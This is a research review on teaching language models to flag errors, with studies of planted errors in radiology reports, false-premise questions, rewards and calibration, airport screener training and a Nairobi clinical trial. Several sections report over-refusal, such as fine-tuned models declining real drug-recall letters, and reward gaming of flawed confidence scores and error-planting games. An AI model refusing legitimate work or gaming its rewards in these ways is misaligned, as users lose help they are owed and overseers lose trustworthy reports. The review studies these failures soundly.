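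Language models can write subtler errors, but they don't always plant the one requested. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, Sun, Teichman and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 plant four types of error. A radiologist and a radiology resident checked 198 of these errors and agreed that 159 (80%) were of the intended type. GPT-4 got 63 of 66 left-right confusions right, but only 30 of 48 negation errors, where the report's conclusion should contradict its findings. In most of the failed negation errors, the conclusion left the finding out instead of contradicting it. A model trained on such examples learns to report a contradiction when the conclusion has only omitted a finding.

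### Two names for one drug

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, studied requests that make sense only if a drug's brand name and generic name refer to different drugs. They chose 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name, and five models that could match such names almost perfectly. They asked each model to write a persuasive letter saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic version instead.

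GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote the letter for all 50 drugs, and Llama 3 8B wrote it for 47. Llama 3 70B refused most often, but only 21 times. With a longer prompt that allowed refusal and had the models first recall how the two names were related, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each refused 47 times and explained that the drugs were the same. Llama 3 8B also refused more often, but usually without the correct explanation.

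Chen and colleagues then used the longer prompt to make training data. Three GPT models were given that prompt with two requests for each of the 50 drugs, one to recommend the generic over the brand and one to recommend the reverse, which gave 300 replies. The researchers paired each reply with the original short request and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 8B on these pairs, in effect training them to behave as if the hints were always there.

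The table shows what happened with 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data.

| | GPT-4o-mini, before → after | Llama 3 8B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 12% → 100% | 30% → 99% |
| Refused and gave the correct reason | 5% → 79% | 0% → 70% |

The paper's discussion gives GPT-4o-mini's starting rate as 9%. The models improved similarly on singers, writers and places with two names. Their scores on ten general and medical benchmarks hardly changed.

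The fine-tuned models also refused some legitimate requests. In a separate test of 20, based on ten real drug recalls, five government announcements and five invented reasons for cancelling an event, GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and Llama with 12. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as over-refusal, because the models explained that the request might be unrealistic. That seems too generous, since declining to help with a real safety recall is a false alarm even if the model gives a reason. The test is also small, and GPT-4o-mini's five refusals out of 20 are compatible with a true refusal rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

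### Noticing, speaking up or refusing by habit

The drug-name result is mostly about how readily models point out errors. The models could already recognize the names before the training, and GPT-4 needed only a longer prompt to point out the errors. Newer models can have the same problem. *Knowing but Not Correcting* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 corrected 96% of false claims presented on their own, but only 10% when they appeared in a routine task that discouraged extra comments.

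Some of the refusals may also be habit. All 300 training requests were illogical, so a model that refused everything would have fitted the data perfectly. The correct reasons given in the refusals don't rule this out. The same reason applied to every training example and every illogical test request, so a model could have learned to include "these are the same thing" as part of the refusal. A stronger test would be to request many similar letters about two drugs that really are different, and check whether the fine-tuned model still described them as the same.

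Training on matched pairs makes it easier to tell a habit from an ability. For *Won't Get Fooled Again*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023) had people write 2,365 questions with false premises, then change each as little as possible to make the premise true. In one pair, the first question asks for software developed by Edison and the second asks for software developed by Bill Gates. Large models of the time often answered the false-premise questions even though they could correctly answer direct questions about the same facts. GPT-3 answered that tiger eggs are larger than chicken eggs, but when asked directly, it answered that tigers don't lay eggs.

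Hu and colleagues trained MACAW, a question-answering model with 11 billion parameters, to label each question as tricky or true before answering. In some runs they mixed in ordinary questions from another dataset. The table adds the share of sound twins rejected and a d′, both calculated from the paper's average rates.

| Training | False premises caught | Sound twins rejected | Ordinary questions rejected | d′ on the pairs |
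|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 1.1% | 0% | 0.9 |
| 256 pairs | 81.3% | 22.9% | 23.9% | 1.6 |
| 256 pairs and ordinary questions | 72.1% | 16.3% | 1.8% | 1.6 |
| 1,187 pairs | 88.8% | 14.6% | 12.6% | 2.3 |
| 1,187 pairs and ordinary questions | 85.6% | 12.2% | 1.4% | 2.2 |

The first 256 pairs made the model much more likely to object in general, which accounts for much of the jump from 8.7% to 81.3%. But d′ also rose, and rose again with more pairs, so the model also became better at telling false premises from sound ones. The starting d′ is a rough estimate because it depends on about one false alarm per 100 questions.

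Mixing ordinary questions into the training data nearly eliminated the model's needless objections to them, but it still rejected 12% to 16% of the sound questions that were paired with false-premise ones. It may partly have learned to recognise which dataset a question came from, which would be little use in a clinic, where faulty and sound notes look alike. The false premises were also obvious to any adult, and Hu and colleagues note that ChatGPT already handled such questions well.

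Developers have met the same problem when training models to refuse harmful requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal, in which models reject harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), because they look like harmful ones. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of the problem to stock refusal phrases in the training replies, which encourage models to rely on superficial cues. Training on only the reasons for refusing reduced false refusals with little loss of safety. If this carries over to medicine, the training reply to the clinic note should start with why 71% is impossible.

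A fair comparison would also include an untrained model with better instructions. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, added one sentence to an AI code reviewer's instructions, telling it to look for what the visible tests did not cover. The share of faulty programs it flagged rose by 31 percentage points, but the share of correct programs it flagged also rose, by 21 points. A training method that produced the same change would achieve little more than that added sentence.

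### Proofreading radiology reports

Sun and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about noticing, because they asked the models to look for errors. They fine-tuned Llama 3 70B on pairs of correct and faulty chest X-ray reports. GPT-4 wrote most of the pairs from scratch and made the rest by altering real reports. Besides negation and left/right errors, the faulty reports contained transcription errors, such as "chloral effusion" for "pleural effusion", and "interval change" errors, such as pneumonia in one lung becoming pneumonia in both.

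They scored the models by F1, calculated from precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the hit rate):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A model that finds every error, but only 10% of whose flags are correct, scores 0.18, although the plain average of precision and recall would be 0.55. Across the four error types, the fine-tuned Llama had an average F1 of 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4 and 0.538 for the original Llama.

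| Error type | Precision, before → after | Recall, before → after | F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79.7% → 87.3% | 58.8% → 68.8% | 0.676 → 0.769 |
| Left/right | 51.4% → 83.0% | 88.5% → 72.1% | 0.651 → 0.772 |
| Interval change | 50.0% → 91.3% | 60.6% → 63.6% | 0.548 → 0.750 |
| Transcription | 72.7% → 91.4% | 17.1% → 75.7% | 0.277 → 0.828 |

Precision rose for every error type, so a general tendency to flag errors can't explain these results. The fine-tuned model found fewer left/right errors but raised far fewer false alarms about them.

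Some of the gain may come from learning what the researchers meant by each error type. The prompt named the four types without defining them, and radiologists normally use "interval change" for a change since an earlier scan. The models could also have identified some of the altered real reports by GPT-4's writing style.

The skill also depended on how the model was prompted. Adding four worked examples to the fine-tuned model's prompt lowered its average F1 to 0.67 or lower. In the Radiological Society of North America's article *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports*, senior researcher Yifan Peng warns that fine-tuning may fit a model too closely to its training data.

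The researchers then ran the fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports from a New York hospital. Both models flagged the same type of error in 606 reports, and two radiologists reviewed 200 of these, 50 for each error type. Both radiologists confirmed the error in 99 reports (50%), and at least one did in 163 (82%). Llama's flags alone would probably have been right less often, because requiring GPT-4 to agree should remove some false alarms. The radiologists reviewed only flagged reports, so the result doesn't show how many errors the models missed.

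Pan and colleagues' system, RadCLARE, is better evidence that training on artificial errors helps find real ones. It combines a small language model with rules about which medical terms can occur together. In 1,000 real reports, it found 437 of 506 errors and raised 58 false alarms, though most of the errors were spelling mistakes. It caught 21 of 24 conflicts with the patient's sex and 16 of 18 with the patient's age. Its rules can cover conflicts such as a prostate in a woman's report.

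About 88% of RadCLARE's flags were correct, but the 1,000 reports contained far more errors than usual. Before the hospital introduced the system, its overall error rate was 4.19%, according to Pan and colleagues. At that rate, only about a quarter of the flags would be correct if RadCLARE's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar drop for another error detector when researchers moved it from balanced artificial test sets to real clinical data.

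### Critics trained on inserted bugs

Software provides the best evidence that planted errors can teach something more general. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that reviews ChatGPT's answers. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

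The contractors then ranked several critiques of each faulty program, and the researchers trained the critic with rewards based on these rankings. The inserted bugs gave the contractors something definite to look for in a critique. When the code had no inserted bugs, the contractors agreed less about which critiques were better. A critic trained only on unaltered code also did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs.

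CriticGPT seems to have become better at noticing bugs, not just more likely to report them. McAleese and colleagues compared a version of it with a ChatGPT model that had received a similar amount of training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on naturally occurring bugs, whereas a model that merely reported more problems would normally lose precision. CriticGPT still invented bugs and reported trivial problems much more often than human reviewers did.

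The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, people who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem made the answer substantially worse. When a second contractor rated such answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings.

This is a sign of transfer, but the two rates are not strictly comparable. The 24% covers only answers the critic singled out, and readers may accept a critique because it sounds confident. The 24% rate also means that about three-quarters of the critic's complaints were wrong or unimportant.

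### Planted errors and natural ones

A model can be good at finding planted errors and still be poor at finding natural ones. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes detectors that were over 90% accurate on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their flags in real software were correct. This is probably partly because real bugs are rare, but the researchers attribute the gap to a mismatch between planted and real bugs. Their detectors improved when a second phase of training used real bugs.

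General models show the same gap. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), the F1 of AI code reviewers fell from 0.847 to 0.066 when the test contained only real bugs. The planted bugs were short and familiar, and each program had one. *RTLReviewBench* (2026), which tests how well models review chip designs, found a much smaller gap. Twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones in the same designs, but they rejected more than a fifth of the correct designs. The "real" bugs were mistakes made by language models, which may be easier for other models to find than human mistakes.

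*A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (2025) raises a similar concern about clinical text. Real errors often depend on context that planted errors lack, and medical experts haven't always checked whether the planted errors resemble real ones.

Software developers have found two ways to make training errors more realistic. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to add features to existing programs and kept the bugs they introduced by accident. Models trained to fix 1,200 of these bugs did 2% better than models trained on 3,000 bugs from other datasets. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) reverses 13,407 real bug fixes, so that a model learns how the working code turns back into the faulty code.

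Hospitals could try the second approach, since laboratories and radiologists sometimes issue corrected results. If a laboratory changed an HbA1c from 71% to 7.1%, the original and corrected reports would make a training pair. Such pairs would include only errors that somebody had caught, so they might not help a model catch errors that everyone misses.

### Errors that the training left out

A vigilant model also has to catch kinds of error that nobody planted in its training data. Chen and colleagues' tests changed the subject from drugs to singers and places, but the error was always to treat two names for one thing as two things. Sun and colleagues trained and tested on the same four types of error. Neither study shows that a model trained on confused names or sides would question an HbA1c of 71%.

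Results for individual error types suggest that much of the learning is specific. *CuraView* (2026), a system for detecting false statements in medical text, measured how much of the possible improvement fine-tuning achieved for each type:

gain = (F1 after − F1 before) / (1 − F1 before)

A gain here is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model covers, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 is a gain of 50%. CuraView generally gained more on error types with more training examples. It gained only 5.0% on negation errors and lost 1.8% on errors about time.

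By the same formula, Sun and colleagues' model gained 76% on transcription errors, which had the most examples, but only 29% on negation errors, which had the second most. It gained 45% on interval change errors, which had the fewest. The number of examples therefore doesn't fully explain the gains, and contradictions may be harder to learn from examples than garbled words are.

To test directly whether vigilance transfers to new types of error, researchers could train a model on left/right, transcription and negation errors, then ask it only to summarize notes with impossible laboratory values and versions of the same notes without the errors. CriticGPT's results outside code come closest to such a test, although rewards played a large part in its training. Rewards also produced transfer in atmospheric science. In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*,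 Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded two models for judging correctly whether a standard formula applies. On physical processes absent from the training, the gap between hit and false-alarm rates was 25 percentage points wider for one model and 55 for the other than when the researchers rewarded the same models only for correct answers.

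## Can rewards and feedback teach a model to notice unfamiliar errors?

Rewards can make a model better at telling faulty cases from sound ones, but mostly for the kinds of error covered in training. Studies have measured gains from paired faulty and sound cases, and from giving credit for declining to answer. Researchers have also rewarded models for stating calibrated confidence, though usually in their own answers rather than in the material they read. Developers have trained error-planting and error-finding models together for software and general reasoning, but in medicine this still seems to be only an idea. Feedback also helps airport screeners find weapons, with similar limits on how far the improvement transfers.

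### When a flag is worth raising

Suppose a correct flag earns a model b points, a false alarm costs it a points, and silence earns nothing. If there is a probability p that a note contains an error, flagging it earns on average

p × b − (1 − p) × a

The average score from flagging a note is positive when p is greater than a/(a + b). With a = 1 and b = 4, the threshold is 0.2, so flagging a note with p = 0.3 gains 0.5 points on average, and flagging one with p = 0.1 loses 0.5. The ratio b/a sets how many needless queries one caught error is worth, in this case four.

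The threshold sets the criterion but doesn't change d′. A model that gives every note the same p will flag all or none of them, so a reward improves d′ only if training also makes p higher for faulty notes than for sound ones.

The right p also depends on how common errors are. If half the notes are faulty, as they might be in training, p reaches 0.2 even when the evidence is four times as likely to come from a sound note as from a faulty one. If only 2% are faulty, the evidence has to be about 12 times as likely to come from a faulty note. A model that still applied the training error rate in a clinic where errors are rare would therefore flag far too many notes.

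### Paying for answers, or for any objection

If a model is rewarded only for choosing the right exam option, it scores zero for objecting to the question and an average of 0.25 points for guessing at random among four options. This holds even when the model has correctly worked out that the question is faulty. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) found that training with this kind of reward made models less likely to refuse unanswerable questions. Adding artificial unanswerable maths problems to the training reduced this effect.

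*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found a similar effect with medical images. It tested models with shuffled and blank images, and found that rewarding only correct answers raised accuracy but made the models depend less on the image. A model trained this way might notice in its reasoning that the image is the wrong type and still answer confidently from the text.

Rewarding every objection causes the opposite failure. False alarms then carry no penalty, so the threshold for objecting falls to 0 and flagging every note brings the most reward. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) describes a related failure with clinical data, in a system where one model alters the evidence to make another reconsider its answer. An early version gave a reward whenever the answer changed. It rewarded harmful reversals as much as corrections, and the reversals cancelled out any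 accuracy gained from the corrections.

### Paired X-rays with automatic scoring

A reward that depends on both faulty and sound cases avoids these problems. The most careful medical test comes from Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph*. They trained Qwen3-VL 8B, a general model, to fill in a checklist of 12 possible findings from a chest X-ray. A separate model, which did not see the X-ray, then judged whether the checklist supported a sentence from a report.

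The X-rays came in pairs whose labels matched on every finding but one. A sentence such as "No pleural effusion" (no fluid around the lung) was right for one X-ray and wrong for the other, so the checker could not judge it from the wording alone. The checklist scored 1 if the checker's verdict agreed with the label and 0 if it didn't.

The researchers tested the result on 273 pairs from new patients with three checkers: the model that had supplied the rewards, a simple rule that looked up the finding in the checklist, and MedGemma 4B. The table gives hit and false-alarm rates calculated from their figures.

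| Checker | Wrong sentences flagged, before → after | Right sentences flagged, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 44.0% → 53.9% | 40.7% → 38.0% | 3.3 → 15.9 |
| MedGemma 4B | 38.1% → 53.3% | 35.9% → 39.3% | 2.2 → 14.0 |
| Model that supplied the rewards | 53.1% → 66.5% | 49.1% → 55.9% | 4.0 → 10.6 |

A checklist that ignored the X-ray would have a gap of 0 between the two rates, so the training did teach the model something about the images. But all three checkers still flagged more than a third of the correct sentences after training, and with MedGemma the researchers could not rule out that false alarms rose by more than 5 points, the limit they had set in advance. The untrained model also did better when it read the sentence first and reasoned step by step, with a gap of 16.1 points and only 18.6% of correct sentences flagged. The labels came from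 a program that reads reports, so they contain errors too.

Rewards weren't clearly the best way to teach this either. In a single development run, training the model directly on the correct checklists widened the gap by 15.1 points, compared with 9.7 for rewards. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, showed no detectable gain and came to list only one finding.

### Why rare errors earn no reward

The learning in Vosoughi's experiment was concentrated in a few findings, and the training method helps to explain why. It compares several attempts at the same case, 16 in this experiment. In the usual form of the method, each attempt gets a score of

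(reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the right ones. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from the case.

For pleural effusion and oedema (fluid in the lungs), 42% to 48% of the groups contained both right and wrong attempts. For collapsed lungs, lung lesions and fractures, only 2% to 4% did. After training, the model still almost never marked the rarest findings.

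Unfamiliar errors pose the same difficulty. If a model never objects to an HbA1c of 71% in 16 attempts, there is no objection to reward. Supervised examples can supply the first objections, and developers can select cases of suitable difficulty. *Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a model to check medical reasoning using a search engine, drops cases that are trivial or impossible for the model. This makes training more efficient, but the impossible cases may include the errors the model most needs to learn.

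Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Judge Before Answer*, used both supervised examples and rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B on questions about everyday photographs. The questions covered 13 kinds of false premise and matching true ones. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 79.5%. Their figures imply that the model caught about 70% of false premises, up from 64%, and wrongly rejected 11% of true ones, down from 12%. It therefore became slightly better at telling false premises from true ones, but they don't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the supervised examples. They also don't report testing the model on a kind of false premise left out of training.

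*CorBenchX* (2025) reports larger gains on planted errors in chest X-ray reports, with detection up 38.3% and correction up 5.2% over the baseline model. Part of its reward is for naming the type of error correctly, which requires a predefined list of types.

### Who grades the objection?

For longer replies, another model often has to decide the reward, and it may overlook the same errors. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) checks for this by planting one error in a medical answer and having a grader score the original and altered versions separately against the same criteria. If both get the same score, training with that grader would reward the version with the error as much as the original.

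Graders also differ in how they treat findings that a checklist omits. Vosoughi and colleagues gave eight grading models checklists that left out a finding, along with a correct statement that the finding was absent. Gemma 3 4B accepted 1% of these statements and Phi-4-mini accepted 97%. When the researchers filled in the blanks as "absent", the measured gain from training grew when scored by the grader that had supplied the rewards and shrank when scored by MedGemma. Some of the apparent improvement in detection may therefore come from adapting to one grader.

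### One model plants, another finds

Once a model catches every planted error in a fixed set, it can learn little more from them, but a second model could keep making harder ones. In *SPC* (2025), a "sneaky generator" changes a correct step of reasoning into a wrong one, and a critic tries to catch it. The winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. *Hide and Seek with LLMs* (2025) adds a model that tries to repair the answer using the critic's diagnosis, which gives the critic an incentive to explain the error usefully as well as detect it.

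With these rewards, the planting model may score best by planting an error that nobody could find. If it changed an HbA1c from 7.1% to 9.1% in a note with no other evidence about blood sugar, it would be rewarded every time and the other model would learn nothing. *SWE-growth* (2026), a system for software, has a fixed "teacher" model attempt the same repair as the student under the same limits. A bug that the teacher can fix and the student can't is probably worth learning from.

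Planted errors can also become too easy. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one model both planted and repaired bugs, and with simple instructions its bugs shrank to superficial one-line changes. Training worked better when the model was told to remove more code and draw on the program's past changes. Training on both roles also worked better than training only on repairing bugs from earlier rounds, which is good evidence that continuing to plant new errors helps. But the model knew that each program had a bug, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether it would notice one unprompted.

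Medicine has nothing quite comparable. *CasePlay* (2026) trains medical models by having one write questions from case reports for another to answer, but it doesn't plant errors. Errors are also easier to confirm in software, because running a program's tests can show whether a change broke it. A clinic note has no such tests, so a medical version would need another way to confirm that an altered note is wrong.

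### Rewards for calibrated confidence

A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it states a confidence of 70%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one reward for this, called RLCR:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If a model has a 70% chance of being right, it loses 0.21 points on average by stating 0.7 and 0.30 by stating 1, so it scores higher by stating its true chance. A model that states its true chance p of being right scores p² on average, which is never less than the 0 it would get for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

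Other formulas can give a deliberately wrong answer a higher score than an honest attempt. Suppose a logarithmic penalty replaces the squared one, adding ln(q) for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. A model that gives its best answer, has a 50% chance of being right and reports 50% confidence then scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with almost no confidence scores about 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that models exploit flawed confidence rewards on practical datasets. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) removes this incentive by fixing the answer before the model states its confidence.

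Medical versions exist for image questions (*CARE*, 2026) and radiology reports (*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, 2026). The second trains a model to state its confidence in a whole report or in each sentence, so a radiologist could check the lowest-confidence sentences first.

These rewards concern whether the model's own answer is right, not whether the note is. A model summarising the clinic note could be 99% sure, correctly, that it had copied the HbA1c of 71% accurately. Wagner's experiments on false assumptions suggest that this difference matters, since the models were almost as confident in their answers when the premise was false as when it was sound. A more useful reward, so far only a proposal, would score the model's estimate of the probability that the note contains an error, which a hospital could then compare with a/(a + b).

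### Credit for abstaining or asking

The simplest change to exam-style scoring is to give part of a point, r, for "I don't know". If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0, a model will score higher on average by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate values of r reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

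*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports results from training Qwen3 8B with a reward that scores expressing uncertainty above giving a wrong answer. Before this training, the model rarely abstained. Afterwards, it abstained on 55.2% of questions in a factual quiz, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. It therefore gave roughly 51 fewer wrong answers and four fewer right ones per 100 questions.

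Abstaining doesn't tell a doctor what is wrong with a note, though. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) gives credit for three responses to a problem with a missing premise: refusing to give a definite answer, answering in terms of the unknown quantity, and asking for what is missing. Asking earns the most, so the best-scoring reply to the clinic note would be "Is it 7.1%, or 71 mmol/mol?"

Several medical systems are also rewarded for asking questions. *ProMed* (2025) scores each question to a patient by how much it adds to the model's understanding of the case. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards useful questions and discourages repetitive ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a strong reward for gathering information may lead a model to ask too much, delay action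 or escalate needlessly. All of these rewards are for finding missing information, and a model could become good at that while still accepting whatever is already in the record.

### From blank images to unrelated ones

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) comes closest to testing whether such training carries over to new kinds of fault. It aimed to train a model to decline when the attached image can't support an answer because it is blank or unrelated to the question. Each version of the model was trained on ordinary images plus a different selection of unsuitable ones. The table shows the average failure rate across ten sets of images, several of them medical, and the rate for chest X-rays alone.

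| Unsuitable images in training | All ten sets | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 74% | 59% |
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Blank | 66% | 67% |
| Unrelated, from the same field | 32% | 45% |
| Unrelated, from another field | 42% | 53% |
| Both kinds of unrelated image | 13% | 28% |
| Blank and both kinds of unrelated image | 6% | 13% |

Training on ordinary images alone made the model worse than no training, which supports the suspicion that training on questions with sound premises teaches models not to object. With blank images added, the model still failed exactly two-thirds of the time on eight of the ten sets. A model would get this result if it had learned to decline questions about blank images but still answered questions about both kinds of unrelated image.

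Training on one kind of unrelated image did carry over to new errors, since the failure rate fell well below two-thirds. Transfer therefore seems to depend on what the training errors have in common with the new ones. To spot an unrelated image, the model has to compare it with the question, which it doesn't need to do for a blank image. However, the model with the most complete training wrongly declined questions at a rate about 22 percentage points higher than the version trained only on blank images.

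Ran and colleagues' results in atmospheric science were more encouraging, since their rewards improved judgement on physical processes that were absent from the training. But the models' task was always to judge whether a formula applied. A model that had learned to check drug names would have to generalise further to question an HbA1c result.

### Feedback and test items for airport screeners

People who search for rare things seldom find out what they missed. One remedy is to insert artificial targets among the real ones. Schwaninger and Wales note that this idea was already familiar when the psychologist Donald Broadbent mentioned it in 1964. Many airports now use threat image projection, which adds a stored image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real bag. The screener then learns that it was a test.

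*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of inserted targets on students searching for letters. In one experiment, T and O were both rare, and students got feedback on 50 extra displays that each contained one of them. When all the extra displays contained the same letter, students found that letter more often in the ordinary displays but were no better at finding the other one. False alarms stayed below 1%.

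Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often, but didn't search more of the display. The inserted targets seem to have worked mainly by changing what people expected to find, and they helped even without feedback. In the experiment that compared students with and without feedback, the two groups together found 78.9% of the frequently inserted letter, up from 70.5%. The rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant.

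Screeners at work seem to generalise more broadly. Michel, de Ruiter and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Training Increases Efficiency in X-Ray Image Interpretation by Aviation Security Screeners*, followed 97 screeners who trained for an average of 20 minutes a week over about eight months. The program told them after every bag whether they were right. Their d′ rose substantially, most of all for home-made bombs. The gain came mainly from finding more threats, not from raising fewer false alarms. The actual scores are secret. The study also had no untrained comparison group, so some of the gain could come from taking the same test three times.

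Michel and colleagues cite another study in which the benefit extended to similar-looking objects that the training had not shown, except for knives. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007), in *Adaptive Computer-Based Training Increases on the Job Performance of X-Ray Screeners*, also report better detection of new items during real work. But a new gun is shaped like the guns in the training. These studies don't show that practice with guns helps people notice a kind of threat they have never considered.

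Inserted items also have to look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 test images from their own airport, where screeners normally caught 88% of the inserted threats. The screeners judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to spot signs of the insertion instead of the weapon, and a model can similarly learn to detect planted errors by the writing style of whatever produced them.

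A hospital could insert faulty notes into a model's daily work in the same way, to measure its hit rate under real conditions. Each inserted gun changes a screener's expectations, but the faulty notes wouldn't teach the model anything until its developers used the results to update its parameters through further training.

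## Do AI checks catch errors in real clinics?

In everyday work, AI checks catch some errors that clinicians miss. But clinicians ignore many of the alerts, and studies so far have not shown that patients do better. The best-studied tool, in Nairobi, uses a general model with detailed instructions, so studies of it can't show whether medical fine-tuning would help. When clinicians check a model's writing, they tend to remove what looks out of place and miss errors that look normal.

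### How the Nairobi tool works

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a one-year internship. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that reviews the officers' notes as they write them.

Whenever an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends everything entered so far to GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI. The prompt describes the clinic, summarises treatment guidelines and gives examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concerns. Yellow means moderate concerns, which the officer can choose to read. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer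 can leave the record unchanged.

Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, described an error the AI tool caught in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*. She thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. Then she saw a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

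The officer doesn't have to ask for a review, but the model's prompt instructs it to look for problems and specifies which ones matter. Penda's staff included examples so that missing vital signs would trigger a red alert. They also made the tool more lenient about incomplete patient histories, which were triggering too many red alerts.

Timing also mattered. Officers had to click a button to use the 2024 version, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. While testing the new version, Penda tried running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the officer had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change.

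### Fewer errors in the notes

For the 2025 study, Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 of them without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows the results for the seven weeks after an introductory month, with error rates calculated from the paper's figures.

| Part of the visit | Visits with errors, without the tool | Visits with errors, with the tool | Relative reduction |
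|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

These are mostly errors of judgement, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic, rather than impossible values like an HbA1c of 71%. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that unusually high error rates without the tool may have inflated the reductions. The high rates gave the tool more errors to catch, so it should prevent fewer in clinics that make fewer.

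The physicians could judge only what the officers wrote down. By the end of the study, officers with the tool wrote longer notes, about 600 characters compared with 490, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. The physicians also often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is less worrying, because random disagreement would usually shrink a difference between the groups rather than create one.

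OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it. Ratings of the same kind of records by two OpenAI models showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19% and 22%) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because the officers had been writing their notes with a model checking them.

In the introductory month, the tool's reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were only 6% and 4%, and neither was statistically significant. Penda then coached the officers and showed them how they ranked against colleagues in resolving red alerts. It had also made the tool faster. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%, but stayed at about 40% in the comparison group, where the tool ran but nobody saw its alerts.

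### No clear benefit for patients

In the 2025 study, 3.8% of patients whose officers had the tool said about a week later that they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and most patients didn't answer the follow-up call.

A later, larger trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), measured the effect on patients by randomising 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Treatment failure, which included death and unresolved symptoms, occurred within 14 days in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the group with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the group without it.

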